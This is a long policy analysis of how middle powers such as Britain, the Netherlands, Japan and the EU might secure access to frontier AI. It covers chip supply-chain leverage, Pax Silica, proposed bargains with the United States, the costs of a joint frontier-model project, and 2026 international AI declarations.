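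Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the British government proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Such a broad power carries the greatest risk of driving developers away, because they could not predict when ministers would use it.

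A narrower law could keep testing separate from enforcement, as Britain does in aviation, where one body investigates accidents and another regulates airlines. AISI would continue to test models by agreement with developers. A regulator could compel access only after a developer had refused to give it, and could block a release only on grounds set out in the law, with a right to a quick appeal. Some developers would probably still become more guarded, knowing that a bad finding might reach the regulator. The government could start with a duty to report incidents, which would place little burden on companies and would not require them to hand over a model.

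Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They want it to help build a British industry of independent testing firms and to research ways of verifying developers' claims. Other institutes, including the American one, already use AISI's Inspect software, which gives it influence that no foreign government can easily take away. But private testers also need access to models, and a British certificate would not oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to provide it.

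## Leverage from the chip supply chain, and the bargain with the United States

Britain can ask an American developer for early access to a model, but it has little to withhold if the developer refuses. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan seem to have more leverage, because nobody can make the chips for the next frontier model without companies based there. However, those companies need American technology, and their governments rely on American military protection.

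### From silicon wafer to AI chip

Nvidia designs its chips in California, using software from a few firms, most of them American. Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, make about half of the world's wafers for advanced electronics, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. The chipmaker coats the wafer with *photoresist*, a chemical that reacts to light, and a lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto it.

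Printing the finest patterns on a chip requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML's machine produces it by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, and mirrors then guide the light to the wafer. Two German firms supply these parts: Trumpf makes the laser and Zeiss makes the mirrors. TSMC builds the processor layer by layer, mostly in Taiwan, and mounts it beside stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy.

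Apart from the wafer figure, the shares in the table are rounded industry estimates from around 2025. The replacement times are rough judgements of how long buyers would need to get most of their supply elsewhere.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share | Likely time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Ten years or more |
| Mirrors for EUV machines | Zeiss (Germany) | 100% | Ten years or more |
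| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% | Three to five years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | About 80% | Two to three years |
| Photoresist for EUV | Several Japanese firms | About 90% | Two to five years |
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO (Japan) | About 50% | One to three years |

The times depend mostly on whether a capable rival already exists. Samsung and Intel can make advanced processors, though less well than TSMC, and the American firm Micron makes HBM. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and it and its partners needed about two decades to get the technology working. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype but had not yet made a working chip with it. All these estimates assume that engineers work at roughly the present pace, so the times could shrink a lot if AI speeds up chipmaking research.

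### When withholding works

A state can win concessions by withholding a product if the lost trade hurts the target more than the supplier, the target can't replace the product quickly, and the supplier can bear the retaliation. Two recent disputes show how much these conditions matter.

In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a political quarrel. Liu describes how South Korea then built up its own producers to reduce its dependence on Japan. Some of the chemicals were easier to replace than Japan's market share suggested, and the restrictions gave Korean chipmakers a reason to pay for alternatives they had never needed.

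China did better in 2025, when it restricted exports of rare earth magnets. Carmakers in the United States and Europe had to halt some production within weeks, and Washington relaxed several of its own trade restrictions in the truces that followed. China lost little by withholding the magnets, other countries could not replace them quickly, and China's economy was large enough to absorb American tariffs.

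The Netherlands would be in a weaker position than China, even though ASML has no competitor. Suppose the Dutch government stops EUV deliveries to every factory that makes AI chips for American companies, and demands guaranteed access to frontier models. The following assumptions are illustrative:

- The lost sales cost the Netherlands €1 billion a month.
- After one month the United States cuts off American-made parts, which costs the Netherlands another €1 billion a month.
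- New machines take a year to install and bring up to speed, so American companies lose nothing in the first year. After that they lose €10 billion a month because they have fewer chips than they planned.

| | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch loss | €23 billion | €47 billion |
| American loss | 0 | €120 billion |
| Dutch loss as a share of Dutch annual GDP | About 2% | About 4% |
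| American loss as a share of US annual GDP | 0 | About 0.4% |
| Dutch loss as a share of EU annual GDP | About 0.1% | About 0.3% |

In euros, the American loss would overtake the Dutch one in the fifteenth month, but as a share of each country's economy it never would. If the whole EU shared the cost, it would lose 0.3% of its annual output, less than the United States would lose. ASML is therefore much more useful to Europe as a bloc than to the Netherlands alone.

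The example leaves out the countries between the Netherlands and the United States in the supply chain. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a Dutch government that wanted to slow American AI would have to block shipments of ASML's machines to TSMC, which would hurt Taiwan before it hurt American AI. The Netherlands could act faster by withholding ASML's engineers and spare parts from machines already in use, but that would hurt Taiwan even more. Approving export licences more slowly would do less harm and be easier to reverse, and it would probably be a more believable threat than a full stop.

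Europe isn't organised to share the cost either. The Dutch government decides on ASML's export licences, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* finds that the lack of a cohesive European chip policy reduces the EU's bargaining power. Since 2023, an EU law has allowed the bloc to restrict exports in response to economic coercion by other countries. The law covers attempts to force a change in European policy, so it might not apply if Washington cut off Europe's access to an AI model for its own security reasons.

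### How American law limits the suppliers

Washington has some say over ASML's exports through the *foreign direct product rule*, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. Liu notes that Washington has used the rule to deny China chip-design software. In December 2024 Washington extended its controls to HBM bound for China, including memory that South Korean companies make in South Korea. ASML is also exposed to American pressure because its San Diego subsidiary makes the light source for EUV machines.

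These American export rules can stop a supplier from selling to China but don't oblige it to sell to Americans, so a Dutch refusal to license machines for an American factory would not break them. The rules still weaken the threat of such a refusal, because ASML could not replace the lost American sales with sales to China without defying Washington, and some of the parts it needs to make machines for any other customer come from the United States.

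Retaliation would also go beyond trade. Taiwan depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and South Korea hosts American troops as protection against North Korea. Neither government is likely to endanger that protection over access to a model, however strong its position in chips. The Netherlands, a member of both NATO and the EU, has more freedom to act, though not much. This is the main reason most proposals for using the supply chain involve offering the United States cooperation instead of threatening it.

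### Amodei's entente

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead, even a temporary one, to gain military superiority, and it would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its aims. Amodei hoped more and more countries would join, until the coalition's rivals were better off accepting the same offer than competing.

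Cooperating with the United States appeals to allies because their contribution matters. American export controls on chipmaking equipment would be far weaker if the Netherlands and Japan sold China whatever it wanted. If an authoritarian government would otherwise take the lead in AI, a democracy has a strong reason to help the United States even without a written promise in return.

But Amodei's plan treats the coalition as a single actor, although one member would have nearly all the frontier developers. He didn't explain how the Netherlands or Japan could hold the United States to its side of the bargain after the coalition had won. In June 2026 his company, Anthropic, had to cut off users in allied countries on American orders. Democracies would have to move fast under the plan, which leaves less time to make the systems safe. Anthropic also benefits commercially from restrictions on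 Chinese developers. These problems don't refute his argument about China, but they mean that allies need terms of their own before they join.

### Help against China in return for access

Forethought starts from a more extreme forecast, in which the United States develops superintelligence and could end up producing, say, 99% of world output. It advises democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to exploit American uncertainty about beating China. They would help the United States stay ahead and in return demand the same commercial access as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces.

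Forethought suggests several ways to strengthen the claim. Allies could host secure data centres for frontier developers in exchange for guaranteed access, which would also give the companies more independence from their own government. Once the developers go public, allies could invest heavily in them. Allies could also build factories, robots and power supplies, since AI needs these to create much of its economic value and most of them are outside the United States. If enough companies sell similar models, competition could leave a good part of the profit with the owners of those factories.

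The bargain's weak point is that allies have few good options if Washington refuses. Forethought sees only one credible alternative, supplying the chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and admits that this is far outside what politicians now consider. A government in Tokyo or Seoul would strengthen the power it most fears in return for access that Beijing could withdraw as easily as Washington could. American officials know this, so they may not believe the threat. It would be more believable from a country far from China that had already lost American access, but few such countries make anything the United States needs.

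A second stage of the plan covers the possibility that allies fall too far behind to bargain. They would press the United States to build superintelligence that refuses to help it attack or subjugate other countries. Forethought itself raises the main objection, which is that the promise would bind only if Americans could not retrain or replace the system, so they would permanently give up part of their military and political control to an AI. Verifying this would be more like predicting who would win a civil war than inspecting software. Less ambitious versions, such as asking for openness about the instructions given to military models, are more realistic and don't depend on the forecast being right.

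Even a successful plan would have downsides, which Forethought says include a higher risk of war and of reckless competition. It also notes that alerting more governments to the stakes could speed up the race.

### Factories in return for frontier models

Anton Leicht's version relies less on chips. In an earlier essay he wrote that a middle power might need to make a strategic contribution so important that a great power couldn't exploit the middle power's dependence. His "Alliance Engine" essay proposes manufacturing as that contribution. American developers have the best models but lack factories, industrial data and people who know how to build complex machines, all of which Europe has. European governments would encourage and subsidise joint ventures between their industrial firms and American developers, and relax the rules on industrial data. As each side came to rely on the other,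 neither could easily take all the gains. Leicht wrote, in a passage Caffarra quotes, that allies with manufacturing capacity could "gain leverage over America's AI industry in return".

Unlike a threat to withhold machines, this bargain draws its leverage from normal business, so no government has to announce a hostile act. American companies that earn money in European factories would have a reason to lobby against a cut-off. The bargain also suits Germany or Italy, which have no equivalent of ASML.

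Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, replied in October 2026 that this was vassalage under a more flattering name. She thinks the dependence would move from cloud computing into the factory. To be useful there, a model would need to take in a firm's designs, trade secrets, customer contracts and prices, while running on computers that an American company controls. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she added that long-term contracts are almost never enforceable and that profits go to whichever side has better alternatives, which a factory loses once it has built its operations around one model.

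She cites the previous generation of digital platforms as a precedent. European developers expected fair terms because app stores needed apps, but with two app stores and about two million apps, each store could lose almost any developer with little effect. A few frontier AI developers could have the same advantage over thousands of manufacturers, even if American AI as a whole needed European industry.

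That is a strong objection to letting each firm make its own deal, but a weaker one to having governments set common terms, for example that industrial data stays on the customer's servers and that a factory can change models within a fixed time. Caffarra's two main points are also in slight tension. She stresses that open-weight models have narrowed the gap with the American ones. If so, a factory could switch models fairly cheaply, provided that its data and software weren't tied to one supplier. Much depends on details such as who owns the records of how the model was adapted to the factory, which are easier to settle before the work starts than five years later.

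Hosting data centres carries a similar risk. Moës and five colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts*, propose judging European AI projects by their effect on the EU's autonomy as well as their economic return. They analysed the EU's planned large computing sites and found conflicts that a purely economic assessment would miss. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* applies the argument to new data centres that are in Europe but run on Nvidia's chips and software, under American corporate and legal control.

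### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, is the closest thing to a bargain. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its founding declaration with the United States in December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). India joined in early 2026. The Netherlands took part in the founding summit but didn't sign until June, with Germany and Argentina, according to *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026). By August the group had roughly two dozen members. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, had only guest status at the start.

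Members commit to working together to secure supplies of everything from critical minerals to finished chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the State Department had always presented the initiative as more about AI than semiconductors. Some Indian commentators had instead seen a club whose members could enforce chokepoints against outsiders. In November the United States and nine partners signed a further declaration in San Francisco. It created five working groups on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure but imposed no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

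Allies have received modest benefits so far. At the June summit the United States committed $50 million in foreign assistance, about a quarter of the price of one EUV machine. It also announced Pax Pass, a platform to help AI supply chain products move between members, and the Foundry School, a training programme with Stanford University. Members can take part in shared AI investments closed to outsiders. The November meeting added a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found it unclear how the governments would pay for these.

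None of these benefits guarantees access to frontier models. Japan, South Korea and Britain had all signed the Pax Silica declaration six months before Washington cut off foreign users in June, and membership did not protect them. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) is dated 25 June, when the US order was still keeping Europeans off Anthropic's two newest models. Nobody has said publicly that the EU asked for the order's withdrawal as a condition of signing.

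The United States has asked for support on AI policy as well as cooperation on supplies. Nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration in June that favours pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). By signing, a government strengthens its standing in the supply chain but weakens its influence over regulation, because it will have a harder time defending strict rules for frontier developers in Washington if it later wants them.

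The State Department letter that Reuters saw in August would add another condition to membership of Pax Silica. Countries that also joined China's rival organisation would lose their place, which at the time affected only Kazakhstan, a major source of critical minerals. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter's warning that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". If Washington follows through, members could not stay in Pax Silica and join China's organisation as a hedge, although joining would be a far milder step than the turn to China that Forethought wants allies to be ready to make.

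Pax Silica could still be useful to allies, because it gives them a regular place to make demands. *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (Ariga, 2026) suggests that they ask for safety standards as well as access. Members could agree that only AI systems with proper testing, audit records and incident reporting qualify for joint projects and shared computing power. South Korea and the Netherlands could press for these conditions early, before armed forces have chosen their systems. The proposal seems more achievable than a guarantee of access, because American companies would have to meet a standard but Washington would not have to give up control. But the Pentagon would probably resist any condition that caused delay, since its 2026 AI strategy treats speed as decisive.

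### What would make an American guarantee credible

A promise of access is easy to make while the United States needs its allies. It becomes hard to keep when the newest model offers a decisive military advantage, or when American officials fear that foreign users will leak it. The promise is likely to hold only while

*gain from breaking it < monthly loss from allied retaliation × months needed to replace the allies' supplies*

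Suppose that breaking the promise is worth $100 billion to the United States, and that losing allied supplies would cost it $5 billion a month. If replacing those supplies takes three years, the loss comes to $180 billion, and the United States does better by keeping the promise. If new American factories cut that to one year, the loss falls to $60 billion and breaking the promise becomes worthwhile. These numbers are invented, but the loss is shrinking as TSMC makes advanced chips in Arizona, and the gain is growing as better models make exclusive access more valuable. Winter-Levy and his co-authors find that chokepoints are most valuable in the futures where AI most threatens middle powers. Those are also the futures where Washington would be most tempted to keep the best models for itself.

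A law would be a better guarantee than a statement by the president. Congress could name the countries covered, require 90 days' notice before any cut-off, and let a court check claims of an emergency. Allied governments would still have no vote on repeal, but repeal takes time, and they could use that time to move essential services to another model.

Physical possession of a model also helps. If a copy runs in a data centre in Rotterdam or Osaka and can start without the developer's permission, its operators could keep it running during a dispute. Washington might refuse to allow this, because the host could also steal or misuse the weights. The copy would also need updates. Ariga compares allied AI with the F-35 fighter, which European air forces own and fly but can't keep ready for combat without American software and parts. Without updates, a frontier model might fall behind within months,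 much faster than an aircraft.

Shares in the developers would give allies some of the profits and perhaps a voice at shareholder meetings, but the companies would still have to obey American export orders. Forethought's most drastic idea is for allies to have the means to destroy American data centres if the United States breaks its word. It suggests this for a much later stage, and no American government is likely to accept it while it has a choice. Threatening to attack an ally's infrastructure could also start the kind of conflict the guarantee was meant to prevent.

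Conditional commitments are more practical than an embargo. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could give American buyers priority for chipmaking machines, materials and memory chips for one year at a time, with renewal depending on continued access to American models for their governments and essential services. If Washington cut off that access, the priority would lapse at the next renewal without a declared embargo. American companies would lose their priority but could still buy, so suppliers would keep most of their income and Washington would have less reason to retaliate. Such terms could deter a cut-off over a commercial or political quarrel, but probably not if the president believed the model itself was too dangerous to share.

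## Building frontier AI together

A country that doubts every American promise of access could try to own a frontier model. Few people think a single middle power could pay for one and keep it up to date, so the serious proposals involve several countries. These proposals differ mainly in whether the United States takes part and how much the members share.

### Three designs

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a project without either host state. They argue for pooling the cost of training a model, because it is the same whether one country or twenty will use the result. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. They project that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion by 2028. At that price, five countries would spend $33 billion in total to train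 a model each, or $1.3 billion each to train one together.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* instead proposes that the United States lead, on the model of the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies help pay and receive tiered access. Brookings prefers a looser arrangement in which countries share what needs scale, such as computing power and perhaps some large training runs, while national companies and agencies build their own models and applications on top.

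| | Middle-power project | US-led allied project | National models, shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Middle powers with AI talent and computing capacity | The United States, its democratic allies and leading companies | Europe, Japan, South Korea and others |
| Funding | Money, computing power, data or staff from each member | Allied governments, companies and large investors | Public borrowing and purchasing, plus private money |
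| Control of the model | Members oversee it and appointed managers run it; rights could depend on contributions | The US government decides; allies can object or leave | Each country controls what it builds on the shared base |
| Safety rules | A general commitment to responsible development | Risk assessment before training, tests before release and military-grade security | Mostly national law, with some shared testing |

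The US-led design has the most detailed safety rules but gives allies the least control. Its computers would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Allies might either use the model through a central service or have licensed bodies in each country hold copies under inspection, much as power stations hold enriched uranium. A central service would leave allies as exposed to a cut-off as they were in June 2026. The paper notes that Britain and Canada contributed scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war.

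National models are the easiest to agree on, because no government has to give up its favoured company. But if countries share only the computers, each still pays for its own training runs and loses most of the saving. If they build their models on a shared base model, every national model will inherit its hidden faults.

### What CERN and Airbus show

Supporters of joint projects often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve states founded it in the 1950s because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any one of them. CERN shows that governments can divide a large fixed cost, roughly in proportion to national income, and keep paying for decades.

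CERN publishes its results, and no member loses when a physicist elsewhere reads them, so it doesn't show that its member states can share a secret. A frontier model has military uses and commercial value, so members of a joint AI project would have to guard it from outsiders and trust one another not to leak it. CERN also had no need to hurry.

Airbus is a closer precedent in some ways. France and Germany started it in the late 1960s, when American companies dominated the airliner market, and it eventually caught up with Boeing. The British government withdrew in 1969, but a British company kept making the wings, so a joint project can survive a country's departure if that country's contribution stays.

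But Airbus did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing in a year until 2003. An airliner can sell for decades, which gives a latecomer time to recover its costs, whereas a frontier model can lose its lead within months. Airbus could also buy American engines, while Washington would have a much stronger reason to withhold chips from a rival AI project. Abecassis and colleagues accept that these precedents would need significant changes to match the pace of AI development, and they want managers who can act without waiting for every member to agree.

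### What $500 billion would buy

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written just after the US government cut off foreign users in June, estimates what it would take to reach the frontier. Leicht offers the estimate both as a plan and as a demonstration of why the plan probably won't happen.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
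| Keeping public support, for example through energy subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented and repurposed computing power at the start | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

At about $500 billion over four years, the project would cost $125 billion a year. The G7 countries other than the United States have a combined GDP of roughly $22 trillion, so the annual share would be

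*$125 billion ÷ $22 trillion ≈ 0.6% of GDP*

That is less than a third of the 2% of GDP that NATO members long aimed to spend on defence. Leicht doubts that Britain and Japan would join at first, and thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are a more likely starting group. Their combined GDP is about $26 trillion, which lowers the share to about 0.5%.

The five largest American corporate spenders are expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. The $125 billion is less than a fifth of that, and at that rate the companies would spend Leicht's whole budget in under nine months. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because those companies also need computing power to serve billions of users, while a new project could at first use nearly all of its chips for research.

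Abecassis and colleagues give a much lower estimate, projecting that a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion by 2028. They also cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier for less. Leicht replies that the published cost of a final training run is misleading because it omits earlier experiments and the AI agents that now do much of a laboratory's work. Kaplan's disclosure doesn't settle this, because it covers Anthropic's training runs but not the computing power the company used to work out what to run.

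Leicht's figure is the safer guide for a government setting a budget, but it is rough. He warns that his chip numbers might be off by a lot. He also sets aside $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, though paying each of them $5–8 million a year for four years would take only $3–5 billion. Delay would probably cost more than either error, since he expects each six months of waiting to add about $100 billion.

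Under Leicht's plan, the governments funding the laboratory would own it and could later sell shares in it, as states have done with Airbus. Their spending would therefore be an investment, but a very concentrated one. If the project failed, the members would be left with debt and data centres full of ageing chips.

### Chips, power, researchers and time

Even a coalition with the money could not buy 3 million advanced chips at once. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that AI chips are projected to take 60% of the output of one of TSMC's most advanced processes in 2026 and 90% in 2027. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies have already secured chips and memory through multiyear contracts, so a newcomer would have to outbid them or wait.

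Washington could also block the sale. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would restrict the machines and materials that American chip designers need if the United States stopped chip exports to the project. This asks less of Washington than guaranteeing access to American models, since it would only have to allow a sale. Nvidia, which wants more customers, would also have a reason to lobby for the project. But the coalition would be using its best leverage to protect a project that might fail, and could not use the same leverage to bargain for access.

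Power is an easier problem. The data centres would need 5–6 gigawatts, about the output of five or six large nuclear reactors. Leicht would spread them across places with spare or quickly expandable supply, including Australia, Scandinavia, Spain and France. He points out that Germany, not known for building quickly, completed gas import terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis.

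Recruiting researchers may be harder than it first appears. Abecassis and colleagues calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count would include a French scientist who has worked in California for twenty years, so some of the 87 would have to be persuaded to come home. Leicht thinks most recruits must come from frontier laboratories, because they would bring unpublished techniques. He calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage" and expects it to become harder as companies divide their secrets among separate teams.

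The project would also need AI agents to write its code, and the best ones are American. According to Leicht, Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival models. Until the project had good agents of its own, its researchers would work more slowly than the people they were trying to catch up with.

If all this went well, Leicht thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of launch. Its members would have to stay in the project through elections, American offers to individual governments and growing public hostility to AI. He would therefore make them commit most of their money and equipment in advance, in a form they could not take back if they left.

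### What exists today

Europe's largest programme, seven planned computing sites called "gigafactories", is far smaller. DW (2026) put it at about $34 billion in public and private money, roughly 7% of Leicht's total. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists minimum sizes of 75,000 advanced chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three. If companies build all seven, Europe would have at least 600,000 chips, a fifth of what Leicht thinks one frontier project needs. Different operators would run the sites for many customers.

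Most of the public money is also less certain than the headline suggests. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than pay for its construction. The EU's share cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. The EU has committed €1 billion so far, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget.

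To find enough paying customers, the sites may sign up large American cloud companies, whose services there might be exempt from the sites' sovereignty conditions. A programme meant to reduce Europe's dependence on those companies could end up renting much of its capacity to them.

The sites will not be ready soon, either. Agence Europe reported that officials expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and operations to start within 18 months of signature. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) announced an extension in November, and the last deadline it lists is 4 February 2027. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reported a target of mid-2028, which now leaves little room for delay.

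The EU is also backing an open model with more than 400 billion parameters, covering all 24 official EU languages. In June the European Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA to build it. The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model* reports that the consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, can use up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year. If the total shared capacity equalled 100,000 modern AI chips, EUROPA would have up to 2,500 of them, enough for about 3 × 10^25 operations over the year at typical efficiency. That is slightly more than it took to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. The model could serve smaller European languages well, but it is unlikely to reach the frontier with those resources.

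Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in early 2026 to cooperate on AI research and computing infrastructure. It could grow into a larger coalition, but for now it is a framework for cooperation between two governments and has far less funding than a frontier model requires.

Neither Canada's Cohere, which Leicht groups with Germany's Aleph Alpha, nor France's Mistral is close to the frontier. Leicht would buy their teams and technology but not build the project around them, because he doubts that top researchers would join companies they regard as having failed. That judgement is harsh on firms that have never had a frontier budget. Brookings notes that Mistral still develops models, but it has also started hosting other companies' models and relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft as a financier and customer.

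### The case for using AI instead of building it

Four months before *The Moonshot*, Leicht and Dean Ball argued nearly the opposite in the Foundation for American Innovation's paper on middle powers, recommending that these countries adapt to imported AI. That would still require difficult work, including contracts that secure access and ways to support citizens when income shifts from wages to capital.

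For most purposes, a model slightly behind the best one is good enough. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) makes this case for Britain and Canada, with manufacturing, health care and shipping as examples. A hospital that fits an ordinary model into its daily work may gain more than one that buys the newest model and barely uses it. Money for a frontier project could instead go toward training the hospital's staff and repairing its records.

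Brookings would concentrate on uses where it matters who operates the system and under whose law, such as power grids, water, railways, ports and hospitals. Buyers in these sectors may reject a Chinese controller at any price. Elsewhere, competing on cost looks hopeless, since China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Governments could create a market by agreeing to buy from one another's suppliers. Factories could also improve a shared model by training it on site, without giving competitors their data.

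This is a good plan for industry, but it is expensive. Brookings expects it to take several hundred billion dollars over several years, similar to Leicht's project. The money would buy more things that are useful even if AI progress slows, including electricity supply and factory equipment. However, the plan would not replace a frontier model if a country needed one to defend itself.

Leicht rejects the compromise of building a model that stays a few months behind the best ones. He argues that a second-best model doesn't help if the best models are decisive and Washington restricts them, and that importing is cheaper if Washington doesn't restrict them. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, calls Leicht's essay the best thing written on the subject but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing.

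The warning seems fair because Leicht's argument treats access as all or nothing, while the frontier premium varies by task. A domestic model that trailed the frontier could still handle tax records and hospital notes, although an open-weight model from abroad might do the same job for much less. Abecassis and colleagues add that a project that fell short would still leave its members with trained people and better data. Those benefits justify some public spending, but probably not $500 billion.

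### Whether another frontier project would make AI safer

A joint project could give more governments a say over a dangerous technology, but it could also add another competitor to a race that already leaves developers little time for safety. Which effect is larger depends partly on the project's design.

The case for a joint project is that it is harder to hide information from several governments than from one. The paper on the US-led design argues that members would have to share evidence about each training run before they agreed to pay for it, which would make a reckless or secret decision less likely. Rivals might also fear a surprise attack less, since anyone planning one would have to persuade several democracies. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a project without shareholders could put more effort into reliability, and that other developers would copy it to compete for researchers.

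The racing objection starts from what a developer risks by pausing. Suppose it wants to delay a model for three months to fix a fault, and each rival has an independent 10% chance of overtaking it in that time. With *n* rivals, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9^*n*

The chance is 10% with one rival, 19% with two, 41% with five and 47% with six. Each extra competitor makes pausing riskier, but adds less risk when the field is already crowded. A middle-power project would also start well behind, so its effect on the leaders would probably be small for the first few years, but would grow if the project succeeded.

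The project could add to the danger in other ways. It would give spies another place to steal a model from, and the researchers it recruited would spread techniques that are now secret. The US government might respond to a serious foreign rival by pressing American developers to move faster.

A US-led project could reduce the number of competitors, since the plan is to absorb the West's other private and national projects once the joint one works. That would ease the race among American companies, though not the one with China. The project would also put the most capable models under a single government. If a president wanted to misuse them, the allies could protest or withdraw, but the computers would still be in the United States.

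Leicht's project has a different weakness. It may be the quickest way to the frontier, but it gives its public owners little more control than they have over a private company. He wants it to be structured like today's frontier companies, with powerful founders, and to keep government representatives out of the technical work. Part of those representatives' job is to warn governments that are slowing the project down. Abecassis and colleagues promise responsible development but don't name a test result that would make their project stop.

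Before releasing the money, members could publish which results would halt training and agree to give an outside institute access throughout. The paper on the US-led design also describes a technical safeguard, in which chips would start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. In a middle-power project, this would give Canada or Germany a real veto. It would also let one nervous government stop the work for everyone, which is a serious drawback for a project that has two years to catch up.

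## What coalitions of governments have agreed

Governments have signed many declarations on AI since 2023. Signing one takes far fewer resources than helping to build a frontier model. In 2026 dozens of leaders called for testing, incident reporting and human control of AI. None of the declarations described below legally binds a frontier developer or its host state.

### From Hiroshima to New Delhi

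The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies whose meetings also include the EU, started the Hiroshima Process under Japan's presidency in 2023. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Since 2025, companies have been able to publish their answers to a common questionnaire about how they follow the code.

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They also backed a scientific report on its risks, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In Seoul six months later, sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to decide in advance which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep it below those limits. Each company set its own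 limits, but the promise was still more specific than most of what followed.

Later summits focused less on safety. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. The United States and China both joined, which was easier because the declaration required so little of them.

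### The record of 2026

The table lists absences at the time of the meeting or signing. The September declaration stayed open for other leaders to join.

| Meeting or text | Who took part or signed | Notable absences | Main result | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 summit in Évian, 15–17 June | The G7, with India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners | China | Commitments on children's safety; talks on sharing incident reports | No |
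| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | A call for testing, shared incident reports and perhaps a new institution | No |
| UN Security Council meeting, 23 September | The Council's members, with outside speakers | Most middle powers, which have no seat | A debate | No |
| Canada–EU alliance, 30 October | Canada and the EU | Open to nobody else | Plans for joint work on computing and on protecting democracy | No |
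| Paris Call, 9 November | Nine states and nine companies | United States, China, Germany, Google, Meta | Promises on testing, shutdown and information sharing | No |
| Informal EU summit in Dublin, 13 November | All 27 EU leaders | None | Calls for investment; a return to AI governance in February 2027 | No |

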